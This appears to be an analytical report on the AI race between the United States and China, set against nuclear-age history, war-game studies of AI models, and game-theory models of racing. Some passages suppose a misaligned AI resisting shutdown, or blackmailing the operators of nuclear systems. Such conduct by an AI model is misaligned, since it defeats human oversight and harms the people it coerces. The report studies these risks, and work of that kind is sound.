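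In a joint statement in May 2025, China and Russia said that the United States' proposed "Golden Dome" missile defence system would upset the balance between offence and defence, according to Daily Pakistan's *China, Russia call for end to cold war mentality among nuclear powers*. They also criticised plans for the system to disable missiles before launch. Both governments have diplomatic reasons to exaggerate the threat, but their statement shows that a missile defence system can cause alarm long before it is built.

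### Cyberattacks on command and warning

A cyberattack might stop a state from launching its missiles even if the missiles are intact. Intruders could block leaders' orders, blind the radars and satellites that warn of an attack, or damage the weapons themselves. An article from the Modern War Institute at West Point accepts that superintelligence might be able to override cyber defences and disable an enemy's command systems.

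The intruders would first have to get into systems that governments keep off the internet, as Stuxnet did in Iran. They would then have to block every route by which an order could reach the crews, without knowing whether they had found every route. They would also have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the victim could repair its communications. Fearon proposes isolating the systems more strictly and protecting messages with strong encryption and printed tables of random codes. He has no solution for an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the people who run the systems, though he suspects nuclear weapons would then be far from the world's biggest problem. Blackmail is more plausible than brainwashing, since spies already use it, but the attacker would have to blackmail many people at once.

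Partial success could still be dangerous. Rendall and colleagues warn that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already compromised its systems, so both might expect to win. Fearon sees a possible benefit if both sides are equally exposed, because neither could trust its own systems enough to start a complex operation. A state might also mistake spying on its warning systems for preparation to blind them.

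### Letting a machine decide

A state that fears losing its leaders or its communications can arrange to retaliate without them. The Soviet Union built a system for this in the 1980s, known in the West as the "dead hand". By most accounts, officials would switch it on in a crisis, and its sensors would then monitor for signs of nuclear explosions. If they detected any and the link to the high command had failed, a few officers in a bunker could order the launch. The system is therefore a precedent for automating most of the retaliation process, but probably not the final decision.

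James Johnson's book *AI and the Bomb* (2023), on which Rendall and colleagues draw, suggests that automated nuclear launch might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. It could also make threats more credible. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites research suggesting that a nuclear threat may be more credible if it is backed by an automated system, because humans then have less control over whether to carry it out. An AI race would make automation more tempting, since a state that expected a sudden disarming attack would gain most from a system that could respond without its leaders.

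To make such decisions safely, an AI system would have to recognise a real attack, almost never mistake anything else for one, and resist enemy attempts to deceive it. Nobody has launched a large nuclear attack, so developers would have to train it largely on simulations. False alarms have occurred, however. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report a false alarm, partly because he expected a real first strike to involve many more. An AI system might have reached the same conclusion, but only if its training had prepared it for such a case.

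Johnson also worries that AI may reproduce the biases of the states and designers that build it, because it learns partly from human data, and that it could give leaders advice whose reasoning they cannot follow. Such advice would make it harder for nuclear powers to signal their intentions to each other. Rendall and colleagues accept that AI might make some decisions more rational, but fear that leaders will rely on it too much in a crisis.

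### Would countermeasures be enough?

Fearon concludes that even superintelligence is unlikely to give a state high confidence that a first strike against well-prepared nuclear forces would succeed. If so, an AI lead would give the United States or China only limited power to coerce the other. That would weaken both Aschenbrenner's case for racing and the first premise of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction.

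This conclusion depends on the defender having time to respond. New submarines take years to build, and Fearon concedes that the speed of countermeasures would depend on politics and organisation. An attacker would also need years to build sensors, missiles and interceptors, and its rival might notice. A cyberattack needs no such construction, so it is the threat a defender is most likely to face before its defences are ready.

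Some countermeasures are dangerous in themselves. A state might preserve deterrence by keeping bombers in the air, dispersing its weapons or hiding bombs in its rival's territory, but each of these creates new opportunities for accidents or theft. A government that found a foreign nuclear bomb hidden in one of its ports might well treat it as an act of war.

Mueller and Brundage stress that leaders' beliefs matter even if a disarming strike is impossible. A government may attack because it fears that its rival will soon be capable of one. In a crisis, it might also put its missiles on higher alert, which its rival could take as preparation for an attack. Fearon largely agrees. He thinks a planned first strike is unlikely and sees more danger in an intense crisis in which each side fears that the other will strike first. He proposes making nuclear forces harder to destroy. That would help,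 but his technical argument can reassure only leaders who accept it, and American scientists could not prove to China that no secret system exists.

### Current models in simulated crises

Leaders might ask AI for advice in a nuclear crisis even if they never let it launch a missile. Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three AI models play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers in 21 games. In each turn, both sides simultaneously chose from 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. They also announced their intentions, and could lie. Sometimes the program replaced a move with a more violent one to simulate an accident, and only the side that made the move knew about the change.

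| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 14% |

Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars resulted from simulated accidents, though the model had already chosen extreme moves. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. GPT-5.2 used tactical weapons in 17 per cent of games without a deadline and in every game with one. This difference could matter in an AI race, because a government that expects its rival to gain a decisive advantage by a certain date also faces a kind of deadline.

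The figure that drew most attention was 95 per cent, which Payne gives as the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals, such as alerts and posturing. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) also describes it as signalling, but Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* presents it as the share of games with tactical nuclear strikes.

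Payne's results are weak evidence of how a model would advise a real president. His study had not been peer reviewed when Live Science reported it in *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows*, and no humans played the same games for comparison. The instructions gave one leader a risk-tolerant style, and some told the player its opportunity might not come again, so some of the aggression may have come from the instructions. The games with deadlines also had different storylines, so it is hard to isolate the effect of time pressure.

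Models showed much more restraint in a second experiment. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight American and Chinese models on 151 scenarios written by experts, about half of them on escalation. Each question was asked five times, with the possible answers shuffled. In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of its answers and threatening to use them in 8 to 22 per cent. Much of the difference from Payne's results may be because Payne's models had to respond to an opponent turn after turn, whereas each question in the benchmark needed only one answer.

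The models were also inconsistent. They gave the same answer all five times to only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. For 24 per cent, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A leader who asked only once would not know that the advice might have been different on another run. Answers also varied by country. Nuclear threats or use made up 31 per cent of answers for North Korea and 10 per cent for the United States. Jensen and colleagues warn that such differences may reflect the countries' real strategies. They had no answers from human experts for comparison, asked only in English, and left out options such as consulting allies or asking for more information.

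### Promises to keep humans in charge

Seven of the nine nuclear powers have said in some form that humans will control decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Jensen and colleagues. Israel and North Korea have not. North Korea may be the more worrying, since it is much weaker than its main adversaries and might therefore find automation attractive.

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". BusinessLIVE's *Humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms, Biden and Xi agree* (2024) takes this wording from the White House and reports that China's official summary made the same point. The wording covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so it would allow AI to interpret radar signals or draw up a list of targets, as long as a human made the final decision. This is narrower than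 the Los Angeles Times's description of the agreement as keeping AI out of nuclear command and control.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi reached a broader understanding in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. He told CNBC the next day that humans should "always be involved" in any military decisions AI makes. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also quotes him describing the agreement as a rule that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Nobody has explained what counts as a major operation. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, which reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to work together to keep AI "under human control".

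The Shenzhen understanding covers more kinds of military action than the Lima statement, but it seems to require less human control. An officer with two minutes to approve an AI system's recommendation would be involved in the decision without having much control over it. The evidence for the Shenzhen understanding is also weaker, because it comes mainly from one official's television interview, whereas both governments published the substance of the Lima statement.

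Trump and Xi also issued a declaration with President Putin that day, agreeing that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". None of its four points concerns AI, according to the account in Ozimek (2026), *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks*. The leaders promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date, and Putin said nobody would be forced to comply (The Korea Times, 2026, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*).

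Neither the Lima statement nor the Shenzhen understanding is known to include any way to check compliance. A government could break either promise by changing software that no foreign inspector is allowed to see.

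## How far does the comparison with the nuclear arms race hold?

Writers on AI and war draw comparisons with the early nuclear age more than with any other period, but they disagree about its lesson. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) think the Cold War shows how rivals can hold each other in check, and in *Superintelligence Strategy* they modelled MAIM on it. An article on the "nuclear fallacy" from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, calls the hope that deterrence will save us a "comforting delusion". Even for the nuclear age, *Rethinking the Bomb* (2019) concludes that neither theorists nor historians have fully explained some of the most important choices American leaders made about nuclear weapons.

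### A race against a rival that had stopped

Fear of a German bomb drove the early Manhattan Project. In June 1942 Arthur Compton, a physicist who led part of the work, warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they could be expected to drop atomic bombs on the United States in 1943. He had no intelligence about the German programme and assumed that German scientists had reached the same conclusions as the Americans. The Germans did understand the physics, but at about the same time they decided that a bomb would take more effort than they could spare during the war, and they kept to small-scale research on reactors.

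The Americans took more than two years to be sure that Germany was not close to building an atomic bomb. By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German project was making no real progress, but General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, thought the evidence too indirect to rely on. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History quotes him as saying that without "positive knowledge to the contrary", the Americans had to assume that Germany's best scientists had the full support of its government and industry. In November 1944 a scientific mission that followed the Allied armies into Europe reported that Germany had no atomic bomb and would not have one soon. The introduction to *Rotblat Account* explains that the physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project the next month because he had only wanted to deter Hitler from using such a weapon. His colleagues stayed,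 and the United States used the bomb against Japan, which was not close to having one.

People who want a national project to build superintelligence cite the Manhattan Project as proof that a democracy can build a decisive weapon quickly. The project also shows that a country can race against a rival that isn't racing. Compton's assumption was reasonable in 1942, when the United States and Germany were at a similar stage. Groves's rule was more dangerous, because failing to find a German bomb could never be enough to satisfy it. An American government that applied the same rule to China would have to assume that a secret superintelligence project existed, even if China's budgets and plans showed no sign of one.

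### A monopoly of four years

The United States was the only nuclear power from July 1945 until the Soviet Union tested a bomb on 29 August 1949. Spies helped to shorten that period. The chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission said in 1950 that Klaus Fuchs, who had worked on the American bomb, had sped up the Soviet one by one to two years, according to Papers Past's *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*. The Federation of American Scientists cites estimates that the spies together saved the Soviet Union about two years. Smithsonian Magazine reports that some of them spied because they thought nuclear war was less likely if no country had a monopoly. An AI company could lose its model weights to an employee who reasoned the same way, even if no foreign agency had bribed or threatened that employee.

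The spies could give the Soviet Union designs but not uranium. The historian Michael Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, describes how Groves secretly gained control of 97 per cent of the world's known supply. The shortage was one of the main things that slowed the Soviet programme. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, which summarises the case for MAIM, recommends treating AI chips "more like uranium", with close records of where they go.

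The uranium monopoly delayed the Soviet Union by less than Groves expected. Judging by its ruined economy, he told the Senate in November 1945 that a Soviet bomb would probably take 15 to 20 years if the work was done in complete secrecy. Gordin thinks he overlooked Stalin's power to send prospectors across Central Asia, strip factories from Eastern Europe and let civilians go without. China's government is richer than Stalin's and would need less terror to mobilize resources. Forecasts of how long chip controls will hold it back could also be wrong, because they tend to assume that a rival will keep spending at its normal rate.

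Some people wanted the United States to use its nuclear monopoly before it ended. Hendrycks and colleagues say that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually an opponent of war, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. In public he argued mainly for threatening war to make Moscow accept international control of atomic energy. In August 1950, after the Soviet Union had tested its own bomb, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews called for a war to compel cooperation for peace, and the Truman administration disowned his speech.

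American planners had already considered such a war that spring and rejected it. They doubted an atomic attack would make the Soviet Union surrender, and believed its army could overrun much of Europe. They also thought most Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant. In mid-1948 the United States had only about 50 bombs.

The United States had a four-year monopoly on the atomic bomb, but this did not give it world domination or stop Stalin from tightening his hold on Eastern Europe. This history counts against the assumption that a dramatic invention must be decisive. It is a weaker reply to Aschenbrenner, who expects a lead in AI to grow by itself, because the atomic bomb did not help anyone design the next bomb.

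### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States offered to give up its bombs to an international system of control. An American committee had proposed that an international agency should run all the dangerous stages of atomic work, such as mining uranium and producing the explosive material. The committee's report left out enforcement to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union. The financier Bernard Baruch presented the plan to the United Nations on 14 June. According to the Department of Energy, he added "immediate and certain" punishment for violators, which no member of the Security Council could veto. Five days after Baruch's presentation, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a treaty to ban the bomb.

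Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* explains that the United States would reduce its arsenal in stages, each only after the matching stage of international control was in place, whereas the Soviet Union wanted a ban before any serious talks about control. The Soviet Union would have had to open its territory to inspectors while the United States still had the bomb, but under the Soviet plan the United States would have had to disarm before it could check that nobody else was arming.

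Inspection was the other obstacle, though the Soviet position was less rigid than it seemed. Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* uses cables from Stalin's archive to show that in November he approved a proposal for permanent international control with special inspection bodies. In October Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation, had warned that the country appeared to oppose all verification. But the Soviet Union would not give up its veto. At the end of December, ten of the UN commission's twelve members voted for a report that included Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan then failed in the Security Council.

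Better terms might not have saved it. Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said many years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. He added that Stalin understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons either.

Rendall and colleagues report that several writers now propose a similar international monopoly on advanced AI research, and they expect it to meet some of the same obstacles. One obstacle would be smaller if the talks came soon enough. The order of the steps mattered so much in 1946 because only one side had the weapon, whereas neither the United States nor China has a superintelligence to surrender. But the United States does have a lead, and would probably be as reluctant to freeze its research first as it was to destroy its bombs first.

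### The attack on China's bomb that never came

The closest precedent for an American attack on a Chinese AI project is the US government's study of an attack on China's nuclear programme. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) reconstructs that study from declassified documents. President Kennedy thought a Chinese nuclear test would probably be the worst event of the 1960s. According to one of his officials, he wondered aloud about sending "an anonymous airplane" to destroy the facilities. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, later dismissed such discussions as "talk, not serious planning or real intent". The documents show that officials drew up contingency plans for air attacks and discussed a commando raid from Taiwan.

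Kennedy wanted Soviet help in stopping China from getting the bomb, but the Soviet Union refused American approaches in 1963 and 1964. Robert Johnson, a State Department official, studied what a Chinese bomb would change, which nobody had done before the planning began. He concluded in late 1963 that it would not greatly threaten American interests or alter the balance of power in East Asia. George Rathjens, an arms control official, objected that Johnson had underrated the danger, since the United States had more to lose than China from the destruction of two or three major cities. Kennedy never read Johnson's study. President Lyndon Johnson, who faced an election and did not want a war with China, decided not to attack.

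American intelligence would have been a poor basis for bombing China's nuclear program. Analysts had expected China to use plutonium, so they closely watched a supposed reactor at Baotou. On 15 October 1964, CIA scientists wrote that a test could happen at any time, but expected it within six to eight months. China exploded its bomb the next day, and the debris showed that it had used enriched uranium. If the Americans had destroyed only the suspected plutonium plant, the test could still have gone ahead.

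The disaster feared from China's bomb did not happen. China did not attack its neighbours with it, and Burr and Richelson think it may even have speeded up China's reconciliation with the United States. Washington turned to trade controls to slow the Chinese programme, as it now does with chips. In 1965 the US Navy still suggested sinking China's first missile submarine on its maiden voyage, because it expected China to have submarine-launched missiles within a few years, but China did not test one from a submarine until the early 1980s. By August 1969 the Soviet Union, which had refused to help the Americans, was itself threatening China's nuclear sites.

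Hendrycks and colleagues cite the American plans as a sign that fear of a rival's rise can lead governments to consider preventive action. Fear can have that effect, but Johnson held back even against a far weaker country that could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. He could also take the risk of waiting, because the United States would still have had overwhelming superiority if his advisers had been wrong about China. A president who believed that China's superintelligence would be decisive could not expect to keep that superiority after a similar mistake.

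### From the missile gap to the hotline

Three years before China's test, the Americans discovered that most of the Soviet missiles they had been racing against did not exist. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had boasted of his long-range missiles after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, and Kennedy had campaigned for president on closing the "missile gap". TIME recounts that in 1955 President Eisenhower had proposed that each side let the other inspect its military sites from the air. Moscow refused, but from 1960 American satellites photographed Soviet sites without permission. The photographs showed that the United States had more long-range missiles than the Soviet Union.

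In October 1961 the American government announced that it had more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union. This corrected the mistaken American belief that the Soviets led in missiles, but it also exposed Khrushchev's weakness, which many historians consider one reason he put missiles in Cuba the next year. A state that has bluffed about its strength may therefore act recklessly when its rival finds out. AI companies and governments also have reasons to exaggerate, and their rivals can't use satellite photographs to check how capable a model is.

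During the Cuban missile crisis, one long message from Khrushchev took about 12 hours to reach Washington and be decoded. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in June 1963 to install a teleprinter hotline. In August they and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections. In 1972 the superpowers limited missile launchers and missile defences, which satellites could count. They did not accept regular inspections of each other's missile bases until 1987.

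The sequence of nuclear agreements supports the view that rivals can cooperate without trusting each other if they begin with what is easy to check. But the first agreements came only after a crisis that might have killed millions, and the world's stock of nuclear warheads kept growing until 1986. In September 2026 the United States and China at least agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents before they had a comparable crisis.

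### Why mutual assured destruction was fairly stable

The nuclear balance took much longer to develop than TIME's essay suggests. The essay says that the American monopoly lasted about four years, the Soviet Union caught up, and the resulting balance prevented catastrophe for decades. But the Soviet Union could not reliably destroy the United States after suffering a surprise attack until the 1960s, and *In Search of Superiority* (Njolstad, 1994) dates "assured destruction" as American strategy to 1964–73. Mutual assured destruction (MAD) then rested on four conditions, which the table compares with AI.

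| Condition | Nuclear weapons from the mid-1960s | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Visible weapons | Satellites could count silos and bombers | Satellites can find data centres but cannot measure what a model can do |
| Known effects | Two destroyed cities and hundreds of tests | Nobody has seen a superintelligence, and experts disagree about what it could do |
| Secure second strike | Missiles in submarines would survive an attack | A state that lost the race might have no comparable AI to retaliate with |
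| Clear threshold | Nobody could mistake a nuclear explosion for anything else | Systems may improve gradually, with no agreed point at which they become intolerable |

AI clearly meets none of these conditions. The third matters most, because it removed the reward for striking first in the nuclear arms race. A state that lost the race to superintelligence might still deter an invasion, since its nuclear weapons would probably survive, but it could not use them to undo its rival's lead in AI.

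MAD also did not follow automatically from the four conditions. Neither superpower fully accepted that it was vulnerable, and each kept looking for new weapons or strategies that would end its vulnerability. Njolstad summarises American policy as "a continuous search for superiority". Rendall and colleagues warn that decades without a nuclear war have made governments act as if deterrence will always work, although it is almost certain to fail eventually. If the risk of failure were 1 per cent a year, the chance of at least one failure in a century would be 63 per cent.

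Since MAIM would have to work before anyone had superintelligence, a better comparison is with the years before 1945. The Soviet Union had agents inside the Manhattan Project, but it is not known to have tried to sabotage it. The two countries were allies at the time, so Stalin had less reason for sabotage than China might have now, but he also had an easier way to catch up, which was to copy the bomb.

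A Lowy Institute article argues that the logic of mutually assured destruction reverses in a race to AGI. If the first state to build AGI gains a permanent and overwhelming advantage, each state has reason to launch an unfinished, unsafe system before its rival does. The article calls this the "suicide region", in which both governments know the technology is unsafe but fear losing the race more.

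Whether a government would behave like this depends on what it expects its rival to do. Suppose it values victory at 1, the present balance at 0.5, defeat at 0 and human extinction at −9, and that any superintelligence built now has a 50 per cent chance of causing extinction. If the rival is certain to build one, holding back has an expected value of −4.5, while racing and winning has an expected value of −4, so the government races. If the rival would also hold back, holding back is worth 0.5 and racing is still worth −4. The Lowy Institute's conclusion therefore follows only if each government is convinced that the other will build superintelligence regardless. Hendrycks and colleagues agree that the prize is large, but expect the threat of sabotage to stop anyone from winning it.

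### What is different about AI

Governments built the first atomic bombs and owned the factories, weapons and secrets, whereas companies build most advanced AI and sell it to the public. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the Manhattan Project consumed 0.4 per cent of American GDP, and say that several corporate equivalents aimed at superintelligence are already under way. Nuclear technology also has civilian uses, but a country can have nuclear power without a bomb, and inspectors can usually tell which it is building. AI chips can switch within a day from running a hospital's software to designing weapons. A government that restricts AI gives up income and perhaps medical progress, but it doesn't have to give up either to ban bombs.

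AI is also far easier to copy than a nuclear weapon. Fuchs gave the Soviet Union knowledge of the bomb, but the Soviets still had to find the uranium, build the plants and test the result. A thief with a model's weights and enough chips has the finished system. An agreement to destroy an AI model would also be hard to trust, because a copy could fit on a few disks.

The unclear threshold makes a breakthrough easier to hide, and a superintelligence would not leave debris as a nuclear test does. American aircraft collected radioactive debris from the first Soviet test within days, and Burr and Richelson report that 11 of a possible 13 American stations detected the electromagnetic pulse from the first Chinese test in 1964. Vague definitions were also a problem in the 1940s. Gordin found that forecasters who gave the Soviet Union "five years" to get the bomb could mean five years to a working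 reactor, to a first test or to a useful stockpile, and some repeated the same figure year after year. He thinks forecasters of AGI have a harder task, because Americans in the 1940s knew exactly how the weapon worked.

The most fundamental difference from nuclear weapons is that a superintelligence might act against its owner. When the Manhattan Project's scientists feared that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere, Compton set the highest acceptable chance at three in a million, according to Hendrycks and colleagues. The scientists understood the physics well enough to calculate that the real risk was lower. Nobody can calculate the chance of losing control of a superintelligence, and experts' guesses differ enormously.

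Unlike a nuclear weapon, a misaligned AI might also try to prevent people from disabling it. Rendall and colleagues suggest that humans and such an AI might fall into a security dilemma of their own, in which people fear being overpowered, the AI expects them to shut it down, and each has reason to act first.

### What carries over

The resemblance is strongest in how governments judge each other. Secrecy forces them to guess and can mislead even well-informed people. Gordin found that the Americans who knew most about the Manhattan Project tended to be the most wrong about the Soviet bomb, partly because each knew only some of the facts. Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the American bomb, wrote in 1948 that the Soviet Union would not have one "for a long time to come". AI companies keep similar secrets from each other and from their governments.

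The American record against four rival programmes shows that the errors went in both directions.

| Rival programme | What Americans expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| German bomb | Compton, 1942: attacks possible in 1943 | Germany never tried to produce one |
| Soviet bomb | CIA, 1948: probably mid-1953, at the earliest mid-1950 | First test in August 1949 |
| Soviet long-range missiles | Air Force, late 1950s: a Soviet lead | 4 Soviet missiles and 40 American ones in 1961 |
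| Chinese bomb | CIA, 15 October 1964: within six to eight months | First test the next day |

A government that always assumed the worst would have been wrong about Germany and the missile gap, but right to bring forward its forecasts of the Soviet bomb. This history is a reason to check the evidence behind each warning about Chinese AI and the interests of those giving it, but not to dismiss every warning. Compton had no intelligence to support his warning about Germany, and the Air Force, which warned of the missile gap, wanted more missiles.

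The fear of a rival's breakthrough is the part of the nuclear arms race that has changed least. Trump called the release of the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model a "wake-up call". In January 1950, four months after announcing the first Soviet atomic test, Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to go ahead. Some of his scientific advisers had urged him to offer the Soviet Union a deal in which neither country would build one. He never made the offer, though the Soviet Union might have refused it, since its physicists were already working on their own hydrogen bomb.

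## Is the race inevitable?

By most accounts, Truman asked his advisers in January 1950 whether the Russians could build a hydrogen bomb. They said yes, and he replied that in that case the United States had no choice. People who think a race to superintelligence is inevitable reason in much the same way. Their argument requires only that each government will join a race because it expects its rival to, even if no one wants one.

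### The case for inevitability

The argument has four steps:

1. The first state to build superintelligence wins a prize that it need not share.
2. If a superintelligence escapes human control, every state suffers, whoever built it.
3. No state can be sure that its rival is holding back.
4. Each state therefore does better by racing, whatever its rival does.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe and the public supported it. According to Roussel and colleagues, the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, replied that an American pause would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The think tank cited the Chinese company Alibaba, which had announced a roadmap to superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment. Aschenbrenner had already called hopes for a safety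 treaty "fanciful", as quoted in the forum post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*.

On this argument, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) traces the game to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, the mathematicians who devised it at RAND in 1950. In the usual story, the police question two suspects separately. Each does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both keep silent than if they both betray.

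### The trust dilemma

Katzke and Futerman think a race to superintelligence is a different game, which they call a trust dilemma. The table gives the value of each outcome to one state. The first column of numbers shows the advocates' view of racing, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe it, and the second shows Katzke and Futerman's example.

| Outcome for the state | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma |
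|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 3 | 10 |
| It races, its rival does not | 4 | 2 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| Its rival races, it does not | 0 | 0 |

In both games, a state should race if its rival does. If its rival holds back, the state should race in the prisoner's dilemma (for a payoff of 4 instead of 3) but hold back in the trust dilemma (for 10 instead of 2). A trust dilemma therefore has two stable outcomes, one in which both states race and one in which neither does, and both states prefer the second.

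The argument for inevitability does not distinguish between a rival that will build a superintelligence anyway and one that is holding back. In the first case, a state that holds back gives up the benefits and still faces the danger. In the second, there is no danger until the state itself creates it.

The difficulty of checking on a rival also matters more in a trust dilemma than in a prisoner's dilemma played once, where a state would race even with perfect proof that its rival had stopped. An official who says that America would stop if it could be sure that China would too is describing a trust dilemma.

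The belief that superintelligence could defeat any army makes the race attractive, but Katzke and Futerman argue that it also makes the race dangerous. If the belief is true, rivals would have reason to attack a project before it was finished, and a system that escaped control could defeat its owner's army too. Superintelligence would also threaten its owner's political system. Whoever controlled an American system, whether a company, a project leader or part of the security services, would have the same advantage over other Americans as over foreigners, and could stage a coup much more easily. They add that the public would have little chance to prevent this if the project were built quickly and in secret. The risk of a coup may not deter a leader who expects to control the system.

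The more a state values mutual restraint, the less it needs to trust its rival. In Katzke and Futerman's example, where mutual restraint is worth 10, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one in nine chance that its rival will do so. If mutual restraint were worth 3, the state would have to think its rival more likely than not to hold back. They conclude that checks on an agreement could be good enough even if they were far from perfect. But they chose the 10 as an illustration, and a government that sees less danger in racing would choose a smaller number.

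A country can try to keep a general lead in AI without racing to superintelligence, so that race may be avoidable even if ordinary competition isn't.

### Fear of catastrophe and fear of defeat

A simple formula in *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* shows what a government has to believe to be in one game or the other. Suppose that nobody building superintelligence is worth 0, winning the race is worth *V*, and a catastrophe costs *D*. If a state's rival holds back, the state should hold back too when the chance of catastrophe is greater than

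*V* / (*V* + *D*).

If catastrophe is as bad as victory is good, the race is a trust dilemma only when the chance of catastrophe is above 50 per cent. That threshold falls to 10 per cent if catastrophe is nine times as bad, and to 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad. According to the post, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have each put the risk of catastrophe from AI at 10 per cent or more. On those figures, the race would be a trust dilemma for anyone who thought human extinction more than nine times as bad as victory was good.

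The formula doesn't include the value of losing, because a state cannot lose if its rival holds back. Fear of defeat therefore cannot turn a trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma, but it does raise the amount of trust a state needs. Suppose that victory is worth 1, defeat −1 and catastrophe −9, and that any superintelligence has a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. If both states race, each has an even chance of winning. A state should then hold back if it is at least 44 per cent sure that its rival will. If defeat is worth −5, it has to be at least 71 per cent sure.

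A state that fears a rival's superintelligence may race to build its own even if it thinks the rival probably will not build one. In one of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States does not. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it builds one. It would hold back if it could lower its estimate for China to below 10 per cent.

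To avoid a race, both governments also have to fear catastrophe enough to hold back. If one of them thinks the danger is slight, it will race whatever its rival does, and the more worried government will then have to race as well. Even if both are worried, each has to know that the other is. This may be the best reason to expect a race, because Chinese and American officials may disagree about the danger, and neither side can be sure what the other believes.

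People who believe in a decisive first-mover advantage seem to favour stronger action. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on exercises in which AGI had appeared and participants advised the American government. Those who thought that AGI gave the first country an advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would have bypassed the government's usual procedures. Participants in an exercise don't face the consequences of their advice, so their opinions are only a rough guide to what officials would do.

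### How large is the prize compared with the danger?

Abraham and colleagues use a model with two equal states, each of which develops AGI at either a normal or an accelerated pace. One of the two is certain to succeed. The model has four quantities:

- *A* is the value of building AGI first.
- *B* is the value of coming second.
- *x* is the chance that a state at the normal pace still wins against an accelerating rival. It is less than 0.5.
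- *c* is a cost that both states bear if either accelerates, such as a higher risk of catastrophe.

If both states choose the same pace, each has a 0.5 chance of coming first. A state that accelerates alone raises its chance to 1 − *x*, for an expected gain of (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). The game is a prisoner's dilemma if this gain is greater than *c* and a trust dilemma if it is smaller.

Suppose that coming first is worth 10, coming second is worth 4, and a state at the normal pace has a 20 per cent chance of beating an accelerating rival. Accelerating alone then raises a state's chance of coming first from 50 to 80 per cent, which is worth 0.3 × 6 = 1.8. If the shared harm is 1, the state accelerates whatever its rival does. If the harm is 3, it prefers the normal pace as long as its rival does too.

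The RAND report's title names only the prisoner's dilemma, but the model allows both games. Which one the United States and China are in depends on *c*, which nobody can measure. Abraham and colleagues also treat the prize and the danger as independent, whereas Katzke and Futerman think that they grow together. If they do, believing in a larger prize would not clearly move a government towards a prisoner's dilemma. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, likewise finds that shared catastrophic risks could create conditions for cooperation.

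The model also assumes that two accelerating states are no more dangerous than one. A state therefore always accelerates if its rival does, because doing so adds no further danger. If a second accelerating state doubled the cost, the state in the example with a cost of 3 would do better to keep to the normal pace even if its rival accelerated.

States make such decisions repeatedly, so Abraham and colleagues extend the model to many rounds. In each round AGI may or may not arrive, and until it does, both states benefit from ordinary progress in AI. They might agree to keep to the normal pace unless one accelerates, in which case both would do so permanently. The threat of losing future cooperation can then keep both from accelerating, even where a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma.

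How well this works depends on how near AGI seems. In the example with a shared cost of 1, we can assume that in each round without AGI, a state gets 1 if neither accelerates, 0.5 if both do, and 1.5 if it accelerates alone. Restraint is then stable if AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, but breaks down if the chance is above about 54 per cent, because the states have little future cooperation to lose. If this is right, the states could keep an agreement more easily by making it before they thought AGI was close. They would also need to notice when a rival accelerated.

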